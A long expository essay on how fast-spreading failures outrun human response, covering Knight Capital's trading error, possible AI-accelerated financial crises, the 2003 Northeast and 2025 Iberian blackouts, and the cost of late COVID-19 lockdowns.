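According to the regulators' figures, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought between 2:32 and 2:45, and the fund accounted for about 35,000 of these. Long-term buyers took about 50,000. If everyone else had behaved the same without the fund, long-term buying would have slightly exceeded long-term selling, so the order probably mattered a great deal. But more than half of the selling came from others, and the market absorbed the second half of the order while prices rose. The speed of the selling, at a time when there were so few buyers, seems to have been more dangerous than the size of the order.

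### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight carried out about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces Knight's accident to changes the firm had made years apart. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

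In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

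The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30, when it could start to do harm. In that time, Knight's system sent them 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth read the flag, started Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges because it had no way to detect that the customer's order had been filled. In total, 212 customer orders led to about four million trades, roughly 19,000 each. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

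Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in an internal account. The monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, gave no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one came from.

The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, presumably because they suspected the most recent change. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so these servers began to run Power Peg too, and the losses grew faster.

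If Knight had followed Sachto and Walcer's advice to reduce the effect first and look for the cause afterwards, it would have disconnected the router. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in an incident like this and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute its staff spent looking for the cause.

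Knight's accident looks like one of Perrow's system accidents, because several harmless-looking faults combined in a way nobody expected. But the SEC thought a simple second check of the servers or a routine for reading the emails could have prevented it. The fast spread of the harm was a separate weakness. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or $2.5 million a second on average. Even if the positions grew at a tenth of that rate at first, an automatic block at the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the orders within about eight seconds.

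### Undoing the trades

On the evening of 6 May 2010 the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, cancelled every trade made at 60 per cent or more above or below the share's 2:40 p.m. price. They could do this because share trades then took three days to settle, so shares and money had not yet changed hands. For a share priced at $40 at 2:40, they cancelled sales at a penny but not sales at $17, which is 57.5 per cent lower.

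The possibility that trades would be cancelled also made the crash worse. A dealer who bought shares at a very low price might sell a related fund at the same time to limit the risk. If the exchange later cancelled the purchase but not the sale, the dealer would owe shares in the fund and have nothing to set against them. Firms told regulators that this uncertainty affected how willing they were to trade. In September 2010, the SEC therefore approved more objective rules for cancelling trades.

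Those clearer rules worked against Knight two years later. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved 30 per cent or more. Prices moved much less in most of the 154 affected stocks, so those trades stood. The losses nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight sold most of its unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount and raised $400 million from investors within days to stay in business. It merged with a rival the following year.

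Cancelling a trade moves the loss from one party to the other. In the flash crash, many of the people who sold at absurd prices were small investors who had made no unusual mistake, and it is hard to see why the buyers deserved to keep the gain. Knight's losses came from its own software, and refusing to cancel its trades gave every other firm a reason to check its own. The refusal also hurt some other traders, because Knight's orders had moved prices against them.

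### Price bands, order limits and their costs

Within weeks of the flash crash, US exchanges began pausing trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. These pauses began only after a bad trade had happened. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing them with price bands, which prevent such trades. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either side of the average price over the last five minutes, and other securities have wider ones. If that average is $40, nobody can trade outside $38 to $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Regulators also changed the thresholds for halting all share trading, none of which had been reached on 6 May. The first halt now applies when the S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent.

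The SEC's market access rule of November 2010 requires brokers to block orders that are clearly wrong, duplicate other orders or would take the firm past a preset amount of capital, before those orders reach an exchange. The rule was in force well before Knight's accident. Knight's compliance department had checked that the existing controls worked and concluded that the firm met the rule. It had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned, and most of Knight's checks were applied before orders reached the router. In 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data by mistake, and it had fixed only that problem. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which settled for $12 million.

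Limits on orders can also stop legitimate trading. Because Knight's internal account held positions from several sources, a strict $2 million block might sometimes have done so. A firm that sets its limits low enough to catch every error will also stop buying in a turbulent market, when sellers most need buyers.

Trading halts can push selling elsewhere. During the flash crash, the pauses built into firms' systems protected each firm but removed buyers from the exchanges all at once. Brokers that normally filled small investors' orders themselves began sending them to the exchanges. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). Dealers could not properly value a fund or limit their risk when some of the shares inside it had stopped trading, so many offered very low prices or none. Investors who needed cash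 and could not sell one holding had to sell another.

A trading halt can also make investors sell sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its share markets for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed them for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The markets hit both limits on the rule's first day. Three days later they closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators dropped the rule that evening. Many observers think investors rushed to sell before the markets shut, which is known as the magnet effect, although Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons.

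The E-mini pause had neither problem. The E-mini trades on only one exchange, so nobody could sell the same contract elsewhere. The pause lasted five seconds, so investors had little reason to fear being locked in. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening. Such pauses are harder to arrange for ordinary shares, which trade on many exchanges.

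### AI and the speed of financial crises

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann similarly argue that AI could compress a whole financial crisis from the days or weeks it once took into minutes or hours.

When trouble starts, a bank or fund can stay and keep lending, perhaps buying cheap assets, or it can run by selling and withdrawing its money. Staying pays if enough others stay. If the others run, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may fail. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to make this choice much faster than human committees. The systems will buy and help stop the fall if they estimate that a shock is small, but will run at once if they predict that others will. Firms that rely on the same few suppliers and similar data are also more likely to reach the same judgement.

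Bank runs have become faster even without AI, so AI would be adding to an existing trend. In 2008 depositors withdrew about $17 billion from the US bank Washington Mutual in ten days. In March 2023 depositors at Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day and had requested about $100 billion more for the next day. Mobile banking, online messages and a close-knit group of large depositors seem to explain most of that speed.

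Official bodies have warned that AI could destabilize markets, but they have had little direct evidence. The International Monetary Fund said in October 2024 that AI could make markets more efficient but also more volatile under stress. It noted that AI-driven funds trade their holdings far more often than other actively managed funds. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms with similar models could take similar positions and then sell together. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, raised a similar concern in 2024 and said that authorities lacked good data on how firms were using AI.

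Some experimental evidence points the other way. In a 2025 study for the US Federal Reserve, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a laboratory trading task that earlier researchers had given to people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less often than the human subjects. With different instructions, they did follow the crowd when that was the profitable choice. The task tests whether traders copy one another, but the run that Danielsson and Uthemann describe can happen without copying, because each system may reason correctly from its own information that it should leave first.

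A fast crisis would also be harder to pause than trading in the E-mini was. An exchange can stop all trading in a contract with one rule, but bank withdrawals and demands for collateral pass through many institutions, and stopping payments harms people who need the money. Before a central bank can lend to a struggling bank, it has to value that bank's assets and agree terms, which can take hours or days. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose that central banks set up lending that starts automatically under conditions fixed in advance, and that they use their own AI to monitor markets. However, a bank that knows exactly when the money will arrive has less reason to keep cash in reserve.

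## The 2003 Northeast blackout and the alarms that failed

Knight's staff knew almost at once that something was wrong, though they could not find the cause. On 14 August 2003, the operators of the electricity grid in northern Ohio spent most of the afternoon unaware that they had a problem. Their alarm software had stopped working, and nothing alerted them to the failure. Shortly after 4 p.m., a local problem turned into a cascade that cut power to an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

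### How a grid carries load

The load on a grid is the power its customers are drawing. Power stations have to match it from moment to moment because grids store very little electricity. Power divides among all the connected paths, and the paths that resist it least carry the most, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line. If one line drops out, its share moves to the others immediately.

Suppose three identical lines bring 800 megawatts (MW) into a city. Each carries about 267 MW and can safely carry 400. If one fails, the other two must each carry 400 MW, their safe limit. If a second fails, the last line must carry all 800 MW, twice that limit.

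A line that carries more power gets hotter, and the metal expands and sags. If the line comes too close to a tree, current jumps to the tree and flows into the ground. Devices called relays detect this short circuit and disconnect ("trip") the line to prevent damage to equipment. The line's power then moves to the remaining lines, which heat up and sag in turn.

Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to be able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator at any time. In the example, the grid meets the rule with three lines but not with the remaining two. Industry rules in 2003 gave operators 30 minutes after a failure to make the grid safe again. Here they would have to cut the flow to 400 MW, so that either line could carry all of it. They can do this by generating more power close to the city. If that is not enough, they can shed load, which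 means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the supply to everyone else.

### The alarm failure at FirstEnergy

FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. At 1:31 p.m. a large generator near Cleveland shut down, so more power had to come in over long-distance lines. The grid was still within its operating limits.

The last valid alarm reached the control room at 2:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The system had no alarm for this kind of failure. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. If the operators had known about the fault, they could have checked the readings screen by screen, though slowly.

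At 2:41 the computer running the alarm program failed. A backup took over as designed, but it also took on the stalled program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both computers down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. The pens on many of the control room's paper charts drew flat lines at the last value they had received.

Each failure automatically paged the computer staff. They restarted the main computer at 3:08, saw that all the expected programs were running and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through. An operator told them at 3:42 that nothing seemed to be updating. Fixing the alarms required shutting down and restarting the whole system, but the operators decided against that because it would have left them with even less information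 while the grid was in trouble. A full restart early the next morning fixed the alarms.

### The regional coordinator's software

A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), oversaw FirstEnergy and 36 other local grids. One of its programs estimated the flow on every line from measurements and a model of the grid. A second program used these estimates to predict what would happen if one more line or generator failed.

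At about 12:15 the estimates went wrong because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected this but forgot to turn back on the setting that ran the software every five minutes, and went to lunch. MISO noticed that the setting was off at about 2:40. By then another line, in southern Ohio, had tripped and the model was wrong again. At 3:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the cause, but an operator mistakenly told him it was in service. The predictions worked again at 3:41, and the software was fully back to normal at 4:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

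FirstEnergy and MISO therefore lost their monitoring on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons. In both control rooms, it took a person to notice.

### Three lines and about a dozen phone calls

Between 3:05 and 3:41 FirstEnergy lost three of the 345,000-volt lines that fed the Cleveland area. The table also includes a fourth line, Sammis-Star, whose loss set off the cascade.

| Line | Tripped | Load, as a share of its emergency limit | When FirstEnergy's operators knew |
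|---|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 3:05 p.m. | 44% | Possibly not until after the blackout |
| Hanna-Juniper | 3:32 p.m. | 88% | By 3:56 p.m. |
| Star-South Canton | 3:41 p.m. | 93% | 3:45 p.m., from a neighbouring company |
| Sammis-Star | 4:06 p.m. | About 120% | Too late to act |

The first three lines were all below their emergency limits when they tripped. They failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them. The company cleared each line's route every five years, which was common in the industry, and inspected it from the air twice a year. A tree-trimming crew working near the Hanna-Juniper line saw it touch a tree.

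The N-1 rule prepares a grid for one failure at a time. Three lines had overgrown trees beneath them and were in the same hot, nearly windless weather that afternoon, so they were much more likely to fail together than if their faults had been unrelated. Each failure also made the next more likely. When Hanna-Juniper tripped, the load on Star-South Canton rose from 82 to 120 per cent of its normal limit.

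FirstEnergy's operators did receive warnings, in about a dozen phone calls between 2:32 and 3:56. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring company to the south, called first to report that its equipment showed the Star-South Canton line had tripped and reconnected at 2:27. FirstEnergy replied that it had no alarm for this and let the matter drop. AEP called again at 3:19 and got the same answer. AEP's own technician then confirmed the event, but AEP dismissed the evidence as a fluke.

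From 3:35, the calls became more frequent. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings, and on the third call they said the plant was close to shutting down. One FirstEnergy operator thought the trouble might be "somebody else's problem". The tree crew reported the contact they had seen but named the wrong line, which the operator could see was still carrying power. At 3:56 the coordinator for AEP's area warned that Sammis-Star was overloaded. FirstEnergy's staff assumed AEP had lost some lines.

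Most of these calls had an innocent explanation on their own, and nobody put them together to see that they pointed clearly to FirstEnergy's own grid. The operators worked on opposite sides of a hallway, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared what callers had told them. The control room also had no wall map showing which lines were in service.

The operators judged the calls against their own screens, where the lack of alarms seemed reassuring, but the callers were relying on separate instruments that still worked. When several independent sources contradict one monitor, the obvious step is to test the monitor. The control system was still collecting the correct position of every switch, so a check at 3:35 should have shown two major lines out of service.

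### From an hour to a few minutes

Harding-Chamberlin tripped at 3:05:41 and Sammis-Star at 4:05:57, so the slow phase lasted just over an hour. As the big lines failed, their power moved to the smaller 138,000-volt lines. At 3:39 these also began to sag and trip, and parts of Akron lost power. By 4:05 one of them was carrying more than 160 per cent of its normal limit. That line touched a tree, and Sammis-Star tripped two seconds later.

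The Sammis-Star line had not touched anything, but its relay measured a very high current and a low voltage, as it would during a short circuit, and disconnected the line. This closed the route into northern Ohio from the east, and power surged onto lines in neighbouring areas. Many of those lines had relays that also treated overloads as faults. The task force concluded that these relays made the cascade faster and wider.

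Most of the damage happened within a few seconds. Lines across Michigan were tripping by 4:10:36, and nine seconds later the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 4:12 the affected area had split into islands, many with too little or too much generation.

No control room could have responded in those six minutes. AEP had already tried to arrange a cut in long-distance power sales to relieve Star-South Canton. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the line failed within ten. (The investigators later found that the cut would have made little difference anyway.)

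Quebec, which borders Ontario, escaped the blackout almost entirely. Only direct-current links connected it to the rest of the eastern grid, and disturbances do not pass through these as easily. But this looser coupling also means that neighbours cannot send help instantly when a generator fails.

### How much load would have been enough

According to the task force's modelling, cutting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. The load on the line would have fallen from 120 to 101 per cent of its limit. The 1,500 MW was about an eighth of what FirstEnergy's customers were using at 3 p.m., and about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 MW that the blackout eventually cut off.

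An earlier cut could have been smaller. The investigators modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW before 3:41. They were not sure these would have saved Star-South Canton, because a tree was already touching it, but they thought a cut of this size would have kept Sammis-Star in service. The cut needed to stop the cascade therefore grew by at least half in about 25 minutes.

The report gives two answers on when it became too late to respond. One passage says that even a large cut in load might have come too late by 3:46, and another puts the last chance at 4:05:57. The difference may be between what was physically possible and what FirstEnergy could do. The model removes the load instantly, but the company had few switches to cut off customers remotely, and its plans relied on sending staff out to do it. It also had no automatic system to shed load when voltage fell.

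Most of the time available for recovery had passed before the operators recognized the problem. The first line failed at 3:05, and at about 3:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. That left about 20 minutes to decide and act.

But the operators did not shed load in those 20 minutes either, and FirstEnergy never formally declared an emergency. The operators had no simulator training for emergencies and did not routinely check whether the grid could survive another failure. To respond well, they needed a working alarm at 3:05 to alert them that a line was out. Even with one, they might not have realized that they had half an hour to make the grid safe again.

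Operators are also reluctant to shed load because customers who lose power will complain, and if the cut works, nobody sees the blackout it prevented. The task force therefore recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. Its main recommendation was to make the industry's voluntary reliability rules mandatory, with penalties, and the US Congress passed a law to do so in 2005.

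### Checking the monitor

An alarm that sounds only when something is wrong is also silent when it is broken. FirstEnergy's operators took the silence to mean that all was well, much as the crew at Three Mile Island took an unlit indicator light to mean that a valve was closed. Software that monitors AI agents during a test has the same weakness, since an empty log may only mean that the recording stopped.

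One remedy is to have the monitor send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, and have a separate device raise an alarm if the signal stops. If FirstEnergy's system had produced a test alarm every five minutes and a simple timer had sounded after two were missed, the operators would have known by about 2:25 that their alarms had failed, some 40 minutes before the first line failed. They could then have checked the screens by hand, asked neighbours for readings and taken AEP's call at 2:32 seriously. The full restart, which was too risky at 3:42, would also have been much safer at 2:25.

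An alarm test has to cover everything between the fault and the person who must act on it. FirstEnergy's computer staff confirmed that the programs were running, but the operators needed to know whether alarms were reaching them. Sending a test alarm and checking that it appears on an operator's screen would show this.

The check must also be independent of the thing it checks. The backup computer gave no protection because it took over the same stalled program. A backup with separate software might have kept working, and so might a timer with its own power supply. The timer can fail too, but it is so simple that it should fail rarely, and the operators get no warning only if the timer and the alarms are broken at the same time.

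### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. Its summary of the findings, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years and the first of its kind. Voltage in Spain rose too high, whereas in Ohio in 2003 it had fallen too low.

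Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the energy that alternating current uses to maintain electric and magnetic fields in equipment. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Generators disconnect themselves if the voltage gets too high. Many generators in Spain had been absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected raised the voltage further and made the next more likely to disconnect.

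ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's conclusions, gives the timing of the blackout to the second. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 MW of generation in Granada. It lost 727 MW in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, which isolated Spain and Portugal, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. This fast phase, from the first of these losses to the separation, took 24 seconds.

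Unlike FirstEnergy, both countries had automatic load shedding, and it activated. It could not stop the collapse because it was designed for a grid with too little generation, and the problem here was high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines, and lightly used lines tend to raise the voltage. Load shedding could have saved Ohio's grid, but it may have made things slightly worse in Spain. An automatic safeguard only helps with the kind of failure its designers had in mind. The panel recommended updating these systems to cope with rapid changes in voltage.

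There had also been a slow phase, which began at about 10:30 that morning, when voltage started to vary noticeably. Later, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings with measures that France and Spain had agreed in advance, but these also reduced the flow on the lines, which raised the voltage. Staff in Spain could connect shunt reactors by hand to lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but they had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the swings. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

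Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, the Spanish operators had working instruments, but shortly before the collapse the readings were still within the permitted range. Spain allowed up to 435,000 volts on lines where Portugal allowed 420,000, which left little room before generators began to disconnect. An alarm set that close to the point where the cascade starts gives hardly any warning, even if it works perfectly.

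The cause became a political question. The blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy, but the government and some experts denied that renewables had exposed the grid to a blackout (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The panel found several interacting causes. Many wind and solar plants ran in a fixed mode that did not respond to voltage, but some conventional plants also failed to control voltage as the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. Red Eléctrica had an expert on the panel, but experts from two unaffected countries led the work.

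### Getting the power back

Most power stations need electricity from outside to start. After a total blackout, operators begin with a few that can start alone, build small islands of supply around them and join the islands together. They must balance supply and demand in each island as they add customers. According to the trade site Digital Substation, restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in Spain. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* calls this a remarkable achievement for an outage of that size.

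In 2003 some areas had power again within hours, but parts of the United States waited four days and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The two recoveries are hard to compare, partly because the 2003 blackout cut off almost twice as much load. Estimates of its cost in the United States alone range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

Both recoveries depended on the automatic disconnections that had spread the blackouts. Relays protect lines and generators from physical damage by disconnecting them, so most of the equipment was still usable once operators had power to restart it. Slower relays might have kept more customers supplied for a few more minutes, but at the risk of burning out equipment that takes far longer to replace than a grid takes to restart.

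## Epidemics and the cost of a late response

Operators of a failing power grid have minutes or hours to act. Governments facing a new disease usually have weeks but can still act too late. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed about 800 people between 2002 and 2004 before health authorities contained it. COVID-19 killed millions, and its virus still circulates. Early in each outbreak, an infected person passed the virus to roughly the same number of others, but people with COVID-19 often did so before they felt ill.

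### How far and how fast a disease spreads

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Epidemiologists write R0 for its value at the start, when nobody is immune and nobody has taken precautions. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1 for long enough.

The speed of growth also depends on the generation time, the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If each case infects 2.8 others and the generation time is six days, new infections multiply by 2.8 every six days and so double about every four. If the generation time were 12 days, they would double about every eight.

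The four-day figure is realistic. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson estimated that the UK epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) write in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that a short generation time weakens contact tracing, because contacts may have infected others before a tracer reaches them.

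### The limit of isolation

After the SARS outbreak, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) found in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* that whether simple measures are enough to stop a new disease depends on two numbers, R0 and θ (theta). Theta is the share of infections that people pass on before they have symptoms, or without ever having any.

Suppose health workers isolate every patient perfectly at the moment symptoms appear. They prevent all the later infections and none of the earlier ones, so each case still infects

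R = θ × R0

other people. The outbreak shrinks only if this is below 1, which means that θ must be below 1/R0. If R0 is 3, the limit is one third. With θ at 20 per cent, each case infects 0.6 others and the disease dies out. With θ at 50 per cent, each case infects 1.5 others and the outbreak keeps growing, even though nobody responded late or made a mistake.

Real isolation misses people. If health workers isolate a share e of patients, the rest go on to infect R0 others each, and the average becomes

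R = (1 − e) × R0 + e × θ × R0.

Delaying isolation after the first symptoms makes an outbreak harder to control, as a higher θ does, because the patient keeps infecting people in the meantime.

If θ is above the limit, health workers also have to trace each patient's contacts and quarantine them before they fall ill. In Fraser and colleagues' model, tracing could cut transmission by a further factor of up to four when isolation was more than 90 per cent effective. Tracing did little when θ was very high, because it starts from a patient with symptoms, and by then most of the infections have happened.

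### SARS and COVID-19 compared

Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 for SARS in Hong Kong at 2 to 4, and θ, the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms or without them, at below 11 per cent. For COVID-19 in England, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated R0 at 2.8. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* uses 48 per cent for the share of transmission before symptoms, based on several earlier studies.

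| | SARS, 2003 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2 to 4 | 2.8 (2.5 to 3.3) |
| θ | Below 11% | 48% (38% to 53%) |
| Highest θ at which isolation alone works (1/R0) | 25% to 50% | 36% (30% to 40%) |
| R with perfect isolation (θ × R0) | Below 0.44 | 1.3 (0.95 to 1.75) |

SARS patients were most infectious about five to ten days after they fell ill. In Hong Kong, patients often waited two days or more before entering hospital, but isolation still came in time to prevent most infections. Isolating a COVID-19 patient on the first day of symptoms was too late to prevent about half of the infections.

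The true θ for COVID-19 may have been higher than 48 per cent, if that figure leaves out people who never develop symptoms. *Bidirectional contact tracing* assumes that 45 per cent of infected people never develop symptoms and that they are half as infectious as the rest. Counting people without symptoms would raise θ to about 63 per cent and R under perfect isolation to about 1.8. At the most favourable end of the ranges, perfect isolation would have brought R just below 1, to 0.95, but isolating 90 per cent of patients would have left it at 1.1.

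Isolating 90 per cent of SARS patients would have been more than enough to control the outbreak. If R0 was 3 and θ was 11 per cent, R would have fallen to 0.6, and isolating 75 per cent would have brought it to almost exactly 1. Health authorities therefore had some room for error, though *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS* suggests they had less. It fitted a different model to Toronto, Hong Kong and Singapore, and a quarter of its estimates of R stayed above 1 even with perfect isolation.

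Models that allow for real delays give a much stricter limit on transmission before symptoms than the simple formula 1/R0. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a COVID-19 study in which, with R0 above 2.5, tracing and isolation stopped the spread when less than 1 per cent of transmission came before symptoms. The formula would allow up to 40 per cent. The difference presumably comes from slow isolation and missed contacts, so 1/R0 is best treated as an upper limit that no real health service reaches.

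Because COVID-19 had a high θ, responses that waited for symptoms failed, but the disease could still be controlled. Tests can find infected people who feel well, and mass testing and tracing reduced transmission in South Korea early in the pandemic. Australia, New Zealand and China pursued elimination with measures that went well beyond isolating the sick.

### Why the visible count is too low

Officials never see the current number of infections, because an infected person takes days to fall ill, get a test and appear in the statistics. Suppose this takes nine days and infections double every four. Nine days is two and a quarter doublings, so when officials read that there were 1,000 new cases, about 4,800 people are catching the disease that day. If tests find only one infection in five, the true figure is about 24,000.

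Deaths come later still. Knock and colleagues estimated that about 1 per cent of infected people in England died at the start of the epidemic. If death comes 20 days after infection, one death today suggests that about 100 people caught the disease on the same day as the person who died. If daily infections have doubled five times since then, about 3,200 people are now catching it each day. England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March 2020 and went into lockdown 18 days later. One death is too little to base an estimate on, but after the first it would have been reasonable to suspect thousands of infections.

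The reported curve can also have the wrong slope. Suppose tests detect one infection in five on Monday. By Friday infections have doubled, but the laboratories are overloaded and detect only one in ten. The number of reported cases is the same on both days, so the epidemic appears to have stopped growing.

The same delay helps explain why control measures took about nine days to show an effect in Pellis and colleagues' study, and it can make an effective measure look like a failure. When restrictions end, the delay can hide a new rise in infections. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*, which presents work by Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman, warned in 2020 that US cases would keep falling for a time after states relaxed their rules in May. The researchers called this a "false signal" that the epidemic was under control.

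In the UK, poor data and slow decisions made each other worse. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, limited testing kept decision-makers from seeing how far the virus had spread. By 13 March it was clear that cases were several times higher than they had thought. Ferguson also blamed scientific caution for some of the delay. His group at Imperial College London published an estimate of the disease's death rate on 11 February, but the government's modelling advisers wanted comparable estimates from several groups and did not report an agreed figure until after 1 March. He was defending his own group's work, and a second opinion guards against acting on a mistake. But at the growth rate he later estimated for mid-March, the epidemic would have doubled in size more than four times during a wait that long.

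### What one week cost

The UK government asked people with a cough or fever to isolate themselves on 12 March 2020, advised everyone to reduce contact on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. In its 2025 report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July.

Knock and colleagues' results match that figure. They modelled the epidemic in each of England's seven health service regions, with separate groups for different ages and for care homes, and fitted the model to records of deaths, tests, hospital patients and antibodies in blood donors. In the model, a lockdown a week earlier cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, and a lockdown a week later raised them to 132,800. The ranges are wide, with 15,900 to 38,400 deaths for the earlier lockdown, so it could have prevented anywhere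 from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

Pei and his colleagues did a similar exercise for the United States, using a county-by-county model of the epidemic. They estimated how transmission changed after 15 March 2020, then applied the same changes from 8 March. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* repeats the exercise for England, and *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* repeats it for Italy.

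| Place | What happens a week earlier | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| England, to 1 July 2020 (Knock and colleagues' model) | Lockdown | 23,000 (47%) |
| England, to 1 June 2020 (separate study) | Voluntary distancing and lockdown | 34,000 |
| United States, to 3 May 2020 | All control measures | 32,335 (49%) |
| New York area, to 3 May 2020 | All control measures | 16,950 (78%) |
| Italy, first wave | Lockdown | 12,800 (44%) |

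These results follow largely from a shared assumption, so they are not fully independent confirmation of one another. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain, points out that moving the whole response one doubling time later doubles infections and deaths, and moving it one doubling time earlier halves them. When cases double every four days, moving everything a week earlier cuts the total by about 70 per cent. The English study, which did move everything, found 74 per cent fewer confirmed cases. Knock and colleagues moved only the lockdown and found a smaller reduction, probably because the earlier advice had already slowed the spread and because infections in care homes, where more than a quarter of the deaths occurred, went on rising during the lockdown.

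The models' estimates therefore depend on whether people would have behaved the same way a week earlier. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of an early draft of the US study, questions this because people might have been less willing to stay at home when the threat seemed smaller. The review also objects that the model attributes every change in behaviour to government measures, although many people were acting on their own judgement. Pei and his colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios were idealised and that uncertainty and economic worries slow real decisions.

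*Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* estimates the separate effects of voluntary caution and government closures in 13 countries. Spain had 23,467 deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic. In the model, closing down two weeks earlier would have reduced this to 3,487, and voluntary behaviour change at that earlier date, without a closure, would have reduced it to 11,430. Early action therefore saves many lives even when it is voluntary, but people rarely become cautious before they see deaths, which result from infections weeks earlier.

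The UK's statistics regulator also thought the Inquiry conveyed too much certainty when its executive summary stated that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. In the Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah noted that the regulator was not questioning the conclusions and linked the wording to the effort of condensing an 800-page report. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, arguing that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

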